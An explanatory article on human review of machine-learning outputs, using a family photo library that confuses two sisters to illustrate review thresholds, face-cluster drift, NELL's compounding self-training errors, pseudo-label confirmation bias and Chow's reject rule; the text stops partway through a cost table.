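# Human-in-the-loop supervision of machine learning: how human corrections keep a system from repeating its errors

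## What a repeated error is and what human review is meant to do

Human-in-the-loop supervision of machine learning is the practice of having people check some of a learned system's outputs and feeding their corrections back into it. A learned system gets its behaviour from examples. If it learns a mistake from them, it keeps making that mistake until something changes the system, which a person's correction can do.

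The running example is a family's photo library that sorts pictures by the faces in them. The library files a picture of Bea, taken in bad light, under her sister Ana, and nobody notices. Over the next few months, more pictures of Bea turn up under Ana, at first dim ones and then some that anyone in the family would recognise at a glance. Some pictures are now in the wrong place, and the library will misfile the next picture of Bea too.

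Two kinds of system do the sorting. A clustering system groups inputs by similarity, without being given names for the groups. A classifier assigns each input to one of a set of named classes, here "Ana", "Bea" and the rest of the family. According to Apple's 2021 account of its Photos app, the app does both. It builds a gallery of the people who appear often, then matches each new face to someone in the gallery or treats it as unknown. Both jobs use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs, such as faces, so that similar inputs lie close together. Sisters are hard to tell apart because their faces are alike, and poor light removes some of the detail that separates them.

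A classifier usually gives each prediction a confidence score. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers, gives the example of a review with a probability of 0.51 of being AI-generated, 0.48 of being human-written and 0.01 of being human-written but polished by a language model. By default, the tool labels this review "AI-generated", which is an accusation against the reviewer, even though the probability that a human wrote it is almost as high. A review threshold addresses this by sending predictions with confidence scores below a set level to a person. With the threshold at 0.80, the tool still classified 79% of reviews automatically and was right on 94.7% of those. The threshold helps because correct predictions had an average score of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for wrong ones. However, about one in twenty of the automatic classifications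 is still wrong, and no person checks them.

If the library worked the same way and gave Bea's dim picture a score of 0.55 for Ana, the picture would go to someone in the family. That person could then correct it, which means replacing the wrong prediction with the right one and leaving a record that the system can use. Photo apps collect these answers in several ways. In Apple's *Find and name photos of people and pets on Mac*, the user accepts or rejects each further suggested photo of a person. Google's *Set up and manage your face groups* offers "Same", "Different" and "Not sure" when two groups may show one person. Apple's phone instructions, *Find People and Pets in Photos on your iPhone or iPad*, include the command "This is Not [This Person]", which is only half a correction because it removes Ana's name from the picture without adding Bea's.

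### Slips, repeated errors and what a correction reaches

A repeated error is a mistake of the same kind that a system makes again on new inputs because the cause is still there. This differs from a one-off slip, whose cause doesn't come up again. A photo library that handles thousands of pictures will get some wrong for one-off reasons, such as someone sneezing or a balloon covering half their face.

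*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, makes much the same distinction between random and systematic errors. Systematic errors share a cause, such as a term missing from the dictionary or a sentence structure that the classifier always misreads, so one fix corrects many of them. Random errors, such as new misspellings and very ambiguous phrases, have no common cause, and a developer can remove them only by adding more and more special cases that make the system worse elsewhere. Human effort is therefore most useful when directed at repeated errors. The guide puts fabrications by large language models in a separate category, since neither a missing rule nor an odd input causes them.

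For image classifiers there is an exact version. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) starts from subgroups of images that have something recognisable in common; in the library, one might be pictures of Bea indoors at night. Write $R_f(z)$ for the risk of classifier $f$ on subgroup $z$, roughly how badly it does there, and $R_B(z)$ for a baseline risk on the same subgroup. The method ranks subgroups by

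$$R(z) = R_f(z) - R_B(z)$$

and counts those at the top, if their risk is high enough, as systematic errors. Subtracting the baseline keeps out pictures that are simply hard. If the library misfiled 30% of Bea's night pictures against a baseline of 5%, the gap would point to a fault in the library. Against a baseline of 28%, the trouble would lie mostly in the pictures.

Human review is needed because software that only compares the pictures with one another can miss a repeated error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) explains why, using datasets that software compiles from scientific papers. If several papers give a figure for the same thing and one of them contains a random error, the wrong figure stands out because the others agree. A systematic error can produce more wrong values than right ones and shift the consensus. Once the wrong values are the majority, no purely statistical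 test can separate them from the truth, and the correction has to come from outside the data, in that case from physics or from a record of where each value came from. In the library, much of that outside knowledge is what the family remembers. If pictures of Bea ever outnumber pictures of Ana under Ana's name, a comparison of faces will pick out the real Ana as the odd one.

When a person moves Bea's picture to the right place, they correct an output, but not necessarily the system that produced it. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) worked with a language model that writes out the steps towards a goal such as baking a cake. They left the model unchanged and added a growing memory of users' feedback on past errors, along with a second model that turned the feedback into edits. Repairing faulty outputs with feedback brought gains of up to 30 points, while avoiding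 similar mistakes on unseen examples brought gains of up to 7, and that was in a controlled setting. The model is old and the two tests differ, so the ratio means little, but the order is what one would expect, since repairing a given output is easier than preventing similar mistakes.

A company can also block an output without fixing its cause. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, and his friend as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from applying the label to anything. When The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) tested the app on a collection that included real gorillas, the search found none. Two former employees traced the original error to a training collection with too few photos of Black people. The block kept the offensive label from coming back, and Margaret Mitchell, a researcher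 who had worked with the Photos team, defended it for that reason. But the block works whether or not the underlying recogniser has improved, and it left the app's search unable to find apes or monkeys.

### Three uses of people

"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements. People may label training examples before the system learns from them, check doubtful predictions while the system is in use, or watch a running system with the power to stop it. Writers on autonomous weapons call the last arrangement "human on the loop". The subject here is the second arrangement, checking doubtful predictions. Labellers don't see predictions that anybody is about to rely on, and a supervisor who stops the system can prevent harm without telling it the right answer.

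An older survey, *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021), sorted the work by whether people improved the data, intervened in the training of the model, or formed part of a system designed around them. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) focus more on who decides. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the machine is in charge and people correct or advise it, and propose "AI-in-the-loop" for cases such as a physician who prescribes a drug and gets a software warning about the patient's diabetes. By their definition, the photo library is human-in-the-loop, because it files every picture itself and the family intervenes afterwards. So is one of their own examples, automated grading in which the instructor reviews the uncertain cases. The distinction affects how a system should be tested. Accuracy is a fair test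 of a machine that decides, but a test of the physician's software has to include what the physician does with it.

Active learning overlaps with human review of a model in use. In active learning, the learning algorithm selects which unlabelled examples a person should label, commonly those on which the current model is least certain. A review threshold can select the same examples, but active learning chooses them because their labels should teach the model most, whereas review checks them because somebody will use the answers. One human answer can serve both purposes. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a deployed classifier that sorts users' comments on software by topic. Two people continually check and correct its output, and the developers retrain it in batches on the corrected comments. Its training set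 had reached 8,757 hand-labelled comments on 40 products and services.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for sending doubtful predictions to people to keep a system from repeating its errors rests on six premises. Each is listed here with what happens to related errors if the premise is false.

1. The doubtful cases include the wrong ones. Otherwise the library files Bea under Ana with a score of 0.97, and no question ever comes up.
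2. A person looks at them. Otherwise the question "Is this Ana?" sits unopened in the app and Bea's picture stays where it is.
3. The person judges rightly. Otherwise an uncle who cannot tell the girls apart in the dark taps "yes", and the mistake now has a human's word behind it.
4. The correction affects more than the one item. Otherwise the picture moves to Bea, and next week's dim picture of her goes to Ana all the same.
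5. The effect lasts. Otherwise the library regroups its faces a month later and Bea's pictures end up under Ana again.
6. There is enough attention to keep this up. Otherwise the family comes home from a holiday with 3,000 pictures, answers thirty questions and never opens the rest.

Human review prevents a repeated error only if all five steps work, from flagging the error to making the correction last. If each step succeeds for 90% of the errors that reach it, only about 59% make it through all five. Reviewer fatigue would lower that share further.

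Some theoretical work openly assumes several of these premises. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) models a yes-or-no classifier that automatically rejects cases with a low probability, accepts those with a high one, and passes the band in between to a person. The paper assumes a perfect reviewer, a fixed budget of reviews, and calibrated scores, so that 95% of cases scored 0.95, for example, are positive. Even under these assumptions, the band sent for review never contains all the mistakes, because one in twenty cases accepted automatically at 0.95 is wrong. The formulas also count each case separately, with no term for the effect of a correction on later cases. They therefore support review as a way to get more outputs right, which is a weaker claim than the six premises imply.

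A model's low confidence in an answer does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports a small check on data that a language model had extracted from clinical trial documents. Reviewers agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence scores, so most of their effort went into confirming answers that were already acceptable. They also agreed with the model on all 24 items randomly selected from the rest. This second sample is too small to show that the score had found the errors, because finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 12%, about the same as among the low-confidence items.

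Classifiers also differ in the share of their errors that come with low confidence scores. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared detectors of hate speech on TikTok trained on human labels with detectors trained on labels from language models. With human labels, between 2% and 14% of the errors had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from one language model and 21% to 39% with labels from another. Some of the detectors trained on language-model labels made fewer errors in total, so a developer who looked only at the error count would choose them and leave reviewers a smaller share of the remaining errors to find.

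The premises can also conflict. The family wants a correction to reach many pictures when the person making it is right, but a wrong correction does the most damage when it spreads that far. In *Issue with naming people on photos after removing previous name*, a post on Apple's user forum, an iPhone owner reports giving one photo of person A the name of person B, after which the phone identified A as B in all of A's photos. The owner removed the wrong name and then could not put any name on those pictures. Nobody has verified the account, but Apple does describe the feature as spreading a name from one picture to others.

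*Face Detection Keeps Misidentifying People as a Family Member*, a post on the forum of the camera maker eufy, describes a user who had corrected the same kind of mistake several times and still found strangers matched to a relative. The user asked whether corrections train the system at all. This is one unverified account, but the question is a fair one to ask about any such product. The New York Times reported that customers with Google's Nest cameras complained of mixed-up familiar faces, and that a support representative advised them to delete all their labels and start over. Doing that also discards the correct labels.

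The design of a system determines which parts of it a correction can change. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) surveys the options for systems that detect defects. Most earlier work used an expert's feedback to retrain the model. One line of work adjusts the decision threshold instead, and the paper's own method edits the stored examples of normal items, without retraining.

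Making corrections last is a separate design choice. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026) describes a reading aid for a body of Sanskrit texts, with a machine-made dictionary that analyzes each written form of a word. Corrections go into a separate file, which the software applies last, over the machine's output, every time the developers rebuild the dictionary, so a corrected entry survives every rebuild. But each correction covers only one word form, and the process that produced the error can produce a similar error on a similar form. The arrangement secures the fifth premise but only a little of the fourth.

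The same project can meet the sixth premise because its texts are finite, whereas a photo library grows for as long as the family takes pictures. The commentary has 1,687 low-confidence forms, 1.8% of all its forms, and reviewers get them sorted by how often they occur.

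## How an uncorrected mistake spreads

A photo library may misfile dim pictures of Bea at a steady rate simply because its software cannot reliably tell the sisters apart. In the running example, though, the misfilings get worse, and even pictures that anyone would recognise as Bea end up under Ana. This can happen only if the first mistake changes something the software uses to file the next picture. In most photo libraries, it changes the group of faces stored under a name.

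### How photo libraries group faces

In 2021, Apple published the method iOS 15 uses to recognise people in photos. The software first finds the faces and upper bodies in a picture. One neural network turns each face into an embedding, and another does the same for each upper body. Upper bodies help when somebody looks away from the camera, because clothes such as a raincoat can be recognised from behind. People change their clothes, so the software compares upper bodies only within a "moment", a batch of pictures from about the same time and place.

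The phone then groups the faces in two passes, typically overnight while it charges. In the first pass, it measures the distance from each new face to the average embedding of each existing cluster. Where clothing from the same moment helps, it uses a weighted sum of the face distance and the upper-body distance. If a cluster is close enough, the face joins it, and the software updates the cluster's average with the new face. Joins in this pass are permanent, so Apple keeps the distance limit strict, which produces many small clusters that each very probably contain one person. Ana might have one cluster from her birthday and two more from a week at the beach.

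The second pass merges small clusters into larger ones, using only faces. It uses a version of hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the median distance between a member of one and a member of the other, calculated from a random sample of pairs when there are too many. The largest clusters usually correspond to different people. The software selects its gallery of known people from them, based on the clusters' sizes, the distances within and between them, and what the user has told the app.

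The phone can assign a new picture to a person without waiting for the overnight run. For each person in the gallery, it keeps a set of typical faces, or exemplars. It approximates the new embedding as a weighted mixture of a few exemplars from the whole gallery, then assigns the picture to the person whose exemplars have the largest total weight. For example, if the best mixture uses one of Ana's exemplars with a weight of 0.4 and two of Bea's with weights of 0.3 each, the phone assigns the picture to Bea because her total is 0.6, even though the single best match is Ana's.

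Immich, a photo library that people run on their own servers, groups faces with a method derived from DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense patches of points, according to the November 2025 version of Immich's *Facial Recognition*. It keeps no averages. For each new face, the software looks for other faces within a set distance. If any of them already belong to a person, it assigns the new face to the same person as the most similar one. If none do, but there are at least three similar faces including the new one (the default threshold), the new face becomes a "core point" and the software creates a new person for it. If there are too few, the software tries the face again after processing the rest of the batch, in case one of its neighbours has been assigned to a person by then. If none has, it treats the face as an outlier, such as a stranger in the background.

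Textbook DBSCAN groups all the points at once. Immich can't do that every time someone adds a picture, so it keeps the people it found in earlier batches and adds to them. The groups can therefore depend on the order in which a family imported its pictures.

### A toy example of drift

The following toy example shrinks an embedding to a single number, so that each face is a point on a line. The figures come from no real library. Ana's cluster holds four faces, two at −0.2 and two at 0.2, so its average is 0. The software accepts any face within 0.6 of the average and then updates the average. When a face at $x$ joins a cluster of $n$ faces whose average is $m$, the new average is

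$$m' = m + \frac{x - m}{n + 1}$$

Bea's faces now arrive one at a time. The first, from the dim picture, looks a lot like Ana, and the later ones look more and more like Bea.

| Bea's face | Ana's average before | Distance | Ana's average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
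| 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

All six join the cluster, because each one moves the average towards the next. By the end, a new picture of Ana at −0.2 would be too far from the average to join, at a distance of 0.69, even though two of Ana's original faces are at that same point.

If somebody removes the face at 0.55 as soon as it arrives, the average goes back to 0. The next face, at 0.70, is then too far away to join, and so are the other four. Removing the face at 0.55 after all six have joined lowers the average only from 0.489 to 0.482, because the other five are still there.

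The order in which faces arrive also matters. If Bea's faces had arrived in reverse, starting with the one at 1.00, only one of the six, the face at 0.55, would have joined the cluster.

The size of the cluster also matters. One new face can move the average of a cluster of $n$ faces by at most $0.6/(n+1)$, which is 0.12 for a cluster of four and about 0.0015 for a cluster of 400. Moving the average by 0.6 takes at least eight faces in the small cluster and nearly 700 in the large one. A wrong face does the most harm when the library has few pictures of a person, which is also when the family has had the least chance to notice anything odd.

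Several parts of Apple's design limit this kind of drift, including the strict limit in the first pass. With a limit of 0.3 in the toy example, the face at 0.55 would not have joined Ana's cluster, and Bea's faces would have formed a separate one. The second pass would then compare the two clusters. Their closest faces are only 0.35 apart, so a method that joined groups by their closest members could merge the sisters at a limit of 0.6. The median distance, 0.78, keeps them apart, and one or two stray faces would hardly change it.

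Apple also filters out faces that are too unclear to give a reliable embedding, because they would build up in the gallery and make recognition worse. That filter could stop Bea's dim picture before it reaches any cluster. And since the phone matches new faces to exemplars, a shifted average doesn't directly decide where they go. But a misfiled picture of Bea could itself become one of Ana's exemplars, and the phone could then match more pictures of Bea to Ana. If the sisters wear matching dresses to a wedding, the upper-body distance also makes a wrong join more likely, and any join that gets through the first pass is permanent.

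Immich has no average for a wrong face to shift, but one wrong face can still bring in others. With the same faces and a distance limit of 0.4, Bea's face at 0.55 joins Ana because it is 0.35 from Ana's two faces at 0.2. Bea's next face, at 0.70, is too far from the nearest real picture of Ana (0.50), but it joins Ana as well because it is only 0.15 from the picture of Bea already under Ana's name. The other four follow in the same way. Without the face at 0.55, none of Bea's faces would come within 0.4 of Ana's, and the software would create a new person for them once three were in the library.

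Immich's settings offer some protection. Requiring more faces for a core point makes it harder for loosely related faces to link up. Immich also advises lowering the distance limit for libraries with twins or other people who look very alike, because a limit that is too low only leaves duplicates for the user to merge, while one that is too high can produce "unsalvageable results". Apple's strict first pass likewise risks splitting one person into several groups to avoid mixing different people. If Ana is split into three groups, the family can merge them with a few taps, but if the sisters are mixed, somebody may have to sort through hundreds of pictures by hand.

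### NELL and the Internet cookies

In these photo libraries, a misfiled face changes the groups but not the network that produces the embeddings. Apple trains its network in advance, partly on pictures from paid participants. Other systems train on their own predictions, treating them as true labels. These predictions are called pseudo-labels, and a wrong one can change the system's predictions for every later input.

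This happened to the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. NELL ran around the clock, collecting facts from web pages. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It then worked in rounds.

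In each round, several components proposed new facts. One looked for phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of" before a city. Another used the form of the words, such as their endings. A third extracted items from lists and tables on web pages, and every ten rounds a fourth derived rules for inferring new facts from old ones. NELL promoted a proposal to a "belief", the project's word for a stored fact, if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several components proposed it with lower probabilities. The components then retrained on the larger set of beliefs. This first version of NELL never removed a belief.

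NELL had correctly listed pies, breads, cakes and cookies as baked goods when it added "Internet cookies", the small files that websites leave on a computer. According to a New York Times article quoted on the blog Moral Machines (2010), NELL had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it came across "I deleted my files", it classified files as baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called what followed an "avalanche of mistakes".

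Carlson and colleagues traced a closely related error through the software. Because NELL already listed "cookies" as a baked good, and web pages often mention that cookies are enabled in a browser, the phrase component learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods. It then proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The component that used word forms gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", so NELL promoted the phrase. The team had wanted components that make different mistakes, because the chance that independent components all make the same mistake is the product of their error rates. Here the errors weren't independent, because both came from the word "cookies".

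The way NELL calculated probabilities made matters worse. If $c$ of the learned phrases pointed to a candidate, the phrase component gave it a probability of

$$1 - 0.5^{c}$$

One phrase gives a score of 0.5, two give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give about 0.94, which is enough for promotion without any other component. The formula counts each phrase as new evidence, even if all four come from one wrong belief. The score is then as high as it would be for four correct beliefs, so a reviewer could not spot the mistake from the score.

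The researchers checked the accuracy of 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run. They found that 90% of the beliefs NELL added in rounds 1 to 22 were right, compared with 71% for rounds 23 to 44 and 57% for rounds 45 to 66. NELL added 88,502 beliefs in the first period and only 76,116 in the last, but the estimated number of wrong ones rose from about 9,000 to about 33,000.

Mistakes that led to further mistakes account for only part of that fall. NELL also found the easiest facts first, because web pages repeat them most often, which left harder ones for later. The researchers named both causes but did not measure how much each contributed. The decline varied widely by category. In samples of 25, record labels stayed at 100% throughout, while card games went from 40% to 20% to 0%. The researchers blamed casino spam, which yielded card game entries such as "deposit casino bonuses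 free online list". Card games were the worst category in the sample and also one of the fastest-growing, with over four times as many entries added in the last period as in the first.

*Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), a set of lecture slides, shows in more detail how one category went wrong. After 100 rounds, NELL had collected 2,636 "emotions". The earliest included shame, guilt and regret, and the most recent included "policy relevance" and "split personality". The phrases it used to find emotions had changed too, from early ones such as "tears of" and "heart filled with" to "browser with JavaScript".

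### How much correction NELL needed

The team began regular reviews in June 2010, spending about five minutes on each category and relation. There were 182 of these at the time, so a full round took about 15 hours. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a feature article about the project, understates the work by putting it at a few minutes every two weeks.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, about three-quarters of NELL's 182 categories and relations needed little or no correction, and 45 needed a lot. For those 45, reviewers could quickly delete everything NELL had added to a category after a certain round, and they could also label some of the wrong entries as wrong. Deletion removed errors that single corrections leave behind. If a reviewer removes only "Internet cookies" from the list of baked goods, "files" is still there, and the next round of training will use it.

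NELL's stored beliefs seem to have become much more accurate after people began reviewing them. According to the project's October 2010 summary, reproduced on the reference website History of Information, the researchers estimated that 71% of the beliefs were correct after six months without supervision. A spot test in July, after the first reviews, gave about 87%. But deleting thousands of bad entries raises that percentage even if the program reads no better than before, and nobody ran a second copy of NELL without reviews for comparison. The figures therefore can't show how much better NELL became at reading.

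In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) counted 85,088 items of negative feedback over 58 months, an average of 2.4 a month for each category or relation. People gave 31% of all the feedback during rounds 100 to 166. When the researchers tested versions of NELL from different dates, the one from round 166 was more precise than those from rounds 261 to 731. They thought the burst of feedback had probably given NELL "a temporary boost in accuracy".

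Precision eventually recovered. By round 886, 85% of NELL's ten most confident new predictions in each tested category and relation were right. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Never-Ending Learning*, an extended version of the same paper, note that human feedback had been falling while accuracy rose. Earlier feedback may still have helped, because those corrections remained in the stock of beliefs on which NELL trained. Over the same years, the team added components, including one that searched the web for further evidence and one that analyzed images, and changed the program so that it could drop beliefs in which its confidence had fallen. Any of these changes could also have raised accuracy.

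Some errors survived all of this. NELL treated phrases ending in "layer" as positions in a sports team, so it listed "cloud layer" alongside "quarterback". The 2018 paper still gives this as an example of an error that spread through training on self-labelled data, and notes that NELL had no easy way to detect that most such phrases were misclassified. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a program learning on its own can check whether its beliefs agree with one another, but not whether they are true.

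There is a partial way round that limit, which the same researchers developed. Take three classifiers that answer the same yes-or-no question, and suppose that their errors are independent and each is right more often than not. If classifiers $i$ and $j$ have error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j)$$

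Three classifiers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. If their errors are independent and every pair agrees 82% of the time, we can calculate that each classifier is wrong 10% of the time without checking any answers. The errors of NELL's components weren't completely independent, so the researchers assumed only that more independent errors are more likely. On 15 of NELL's categories, their estimates were within 0.01 of the true accuracy on average.

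That result depends on the classifiers disagreeing when one of them is wrong. Three classifiers that all make the same mistakes always agree, so the equations give each an error rate of zero. "Persistent cookies" got into NELL because two components made the same mistake.

### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labels

Researchers call the general problem confirmation bias, after the human habit of noticing whatever fits an existing belief. Suppose the family's library used a classifier that retrained on its own answers, and this classifier gave Bea's dim picture a score of 0.55 for Ana and 0.45 for Bea. The pseudo-label would be "Ana", with no record of the uncertainty. Training reduces a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the score for the labelled class, which here is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. It can reduce the loss on this picture only by raising the score for Ana.

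A pseudo-label of this kind always pushes a score further in the direction it already leans. After several rounds, the same picture might score 0.90 for Ana, above a review threshold of 0.80, although nobody has added any information about whose face it is.

A system can still improve by training on its own output. If it starts out fairly accurate, most of its pseudo-labels are right, and what it learns from them can outweigh what it learns from the wrong ones. RoyChowdhury, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested this with pictures of celebrities in *Improving Face Recognition by Clustering Unlabeled Faces in the Wild*. They trained a face-recognition network on labelled pictures of about 8,400 people and used it to sort pictures of another 8,400 people into clusters. They then trained the network again from scratch on both sets, using each cluster as a pseudo-label for one person. The clusters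 contained mistakes, and the paper illustrates this with a picture of George Bush senior that was placed among pictures of his son, much as Bea's was placed among her sister's.

The network still improved after retraining. In one test, at a setting where it wrongly matched only one in 10,000 pairs of different people, it accepted 69.6% of genuine matches before retraining and 77.7% afterwards. A second round of clustering, with the improved network, produced purer clusters and raised the figure to 78.8%. With true labels for the second set of people, it would have been 81.0%. Even a crude clustering method that often put different people together, with a precision of only 56%, brought the figure to 78.0%.

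In this experiment the second round improved on the first, whereas NELL's later rounds were worse than its earlier ones. A likely reason is the amount of human-labelled data. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had about as many labelled pictures as pseudo-labelled ones, and they included all the labelled ones every time they trained. NELL had around a dozen human examples for each category and thousands of entries of its own. The comparison is loose, since the two systems have little else in common, but it suggests that a fixed set of human labels can keep self-training from compounding its errors.

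Retraining went less well when the unlabelled pictures included people who were already in the labelled set. About 8,500 people were in both sets, and clustering gave each of them a second identity, so the retrained network would learn to treat one person as two. It named the right person at the first attempt 93.7% of the time, down from 94.5% before retraining. The researchers' conclusion that naive retraining "clearly hurts performance" is stronger than their results warrant, because the share of genuine matches at the strict setting rose from 75.1% to 79.4%. But when they set aside the people who appeared twice and clustered only the rest, the two figures were 94.8% and 82.6%, so the wrong labels had lowered both measures, including the one that improved overall.

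RoyChowdhury and colleagues also tried giving less weight to doubtful pseudo-labels. If $p$ is the estimated probability that a face is in the wrong cluster, and $L$ is the usual loss for that face, they trained with

$$L' = (1 - p)^{\gamma} L$$

and set $\gamma$ to 1, so a face with a 90% chance of being in the wrong cluster counts for a tenth as much as a certain one. In a larger experiment, this raised the share of genuine matches at the strict setting from 81.9% to 90.2%. The estimate of $p$ depends on how narrowly a face's best cluster beats its second-best. The method can therefore discount a picture of Bea that the software nearly gave to Bea. If the software puts her under Ana by a wide margin, the wrong label keeps its full weight.

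According to the researchers, such errors are worrying because wrong labels from clustering are structured rather than random, and a deep network memorises structured errors quickly. Random errors in Ana's pictures would push the network in different directions and partly cancel out, but if almost every dim picture of Bea is labelled as Ana, very few correct labels remain to counteract the mistake.

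The hate-speech detectors in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* had a related problem, in that they made errors with high confidence. These errors aren't confirmation bias in the strict sense, because the detectors learned from another model's labels rather than their own.

### Three causes of repetition

Bea's pictures can keep ending up under Ana for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

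The first is an unchanged rule. If the network gives dim pictures of the two sisters nearly the same embedding, it will do so again next week. The second dim picture would have gone wrong even if the family had never taken the first. The error rate therefore stays about level, apart from changes in the pictures themselves, such as more indoor shots in winter. Correcting Ana's album doesn't affect where the next picture goes, so somebody has to change the network, the distance limit or whatever else decides that.

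A shifted group average raises the error rate, as in the toy example, and a misfiled face that acts as a bridge can raise it too. The group that the network compares new faces with has changed, although the network itself is the same. To restore the group, somebody has to remove every misfiled face and recalculate the average.

When a system trains on wrong pseudo-labels, the mistake gets into the network itself, or into learned phrases like NELL's. Moving the pictures back to Bea doesn't remove the fault until the system trains again on better labels. NELL was easier to repair than most systems. Mitchell and colleagues explain that its state at any time depended entirely on its stored beliefs, so the team could delete a category's entries back to a round when it was still sound and let the components retrain. A developer can do something similar with a neural network only by keeping an earlier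 copy or by training again from labels that people have cleaned up.

The causes can occur together, and they look the same to the family. A developer can tell them apart by setting aside a few of Bea's dim pictures before anything goes wrong and having the software score them every month without storing them. If the software assigns them to Ana with the same scores every time, the rule was wrong from the start. If the scores for Ana rise, the developer can remove the misfiled faces from Ana's group and test again. A drop back to the earlier scores indicates that those faces had shifted the group, while scores that stay high mean that the system has trained on the mistake.

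## How a system chooses which predictions people check

A family can correct predictions only for the pictures that somebody looks at. In a library of 50,000 pictures, the software has to choose which ones to ask about. It usually ranks its predictions from most to least doubtful and shows people the most doubtful ones. This works only if most of the wrong predictions are near the top of that list.

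### Measures of doubt

Suppose a classifier gives a face a probability of 0.55 for Ana, 0.40 for Bea and 0.05 for their mother. The simplest measure of doubt is the top probability, here 0.55, which many systems use as the confidence score. The margin is the gap between the two best classes, here 0.15. Entropy takes every class into account:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy for this face is 0.85. It would be 0 if the classifier were certain of one person and 1.10 if it gave all three people the same probability.

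The measures can disagree about which picture is more doubtful:

| | Ana | Bea | Mother | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Picture 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

If the family has time for only one question, the margin selects picture 1 and entropy selects picture 2. The top probability ranks them equally. The margin suits a library where the system's main problem is confusing two sisters, because it uses only the probabilities of the two most likely names. With just two possible names, all three measures would put the pictures in the same order.

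Probabilities that have to add up to one also hide something. A classifier commonly starts with a raw score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Raw scores of 2.2 for Ana and 2.0 for Bea give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, but so do scores of 8.2 and 8.0. In the first case the face may not look much like either sister. Energy, which a wildlife project in Gorongosa, Mozambique, used to choose pictures for people to check, keeps this information. For raw scores $z_k$ it is

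$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which gives about −2.8 for the first pair of scores and −8.8 for the second. A higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, calls these two situations ambiguity and novelty. A dim picture of Bea is ambiguous, and more training pictures may not help if the poor light has removed the details that distinguish her from Ana. A new baby cousin is a novelty. Many classifiers learn only the boundaries between known classes, so they can't detect that a face is unlike any they trained on, and they may give the baby a high score for somebody else.

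A library that works with distances between faces can use those distances instead of probabilities. A face about equally far from Ana's group and Bea's is ambiguous, while one far from everybody is new. The survey also describes ways to measure doubt without scores, such as training several classifiers to see whether they disagree, or rotating a picture slightly to see whether the answer changes.

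### When a check is worth its cost

Once predictions are ranked, someone still has to decide how far down the list people should check. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied this problem in machines that read printed characters, some of which were spoiled by bad printing or by noise in the device. He weighted the consequences of the machine's decisions and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. Later authors usually cite a 1970 paper of his for the result, which they call Chow's rule.

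Let $s$ be the probability that a prediction is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a review. If the software accepts the prediction, the expected cost is $(1-s)C_e$. If a person who never makes mistakes checks it, the cost is $C_r$. The check is worthwhile when

$$(1-s)\,C_e > C_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 1-s > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

Suppose a misfiled picture in the library wastes ten minutes of the family's time later, and checking a picture takes half a minute. Half a minute is 5% of ten minutes, so the family should check any picture with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This means the review threshold is a 0.95 probability of being right.

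Real reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer is wrong at a rate $h$, a review costs $C_r + hC_e$, and the rule becomes

$$s < 1 - h - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90. The table shows the expected time lost, in minutes, for three pictures.

| Score | Accept | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
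| 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

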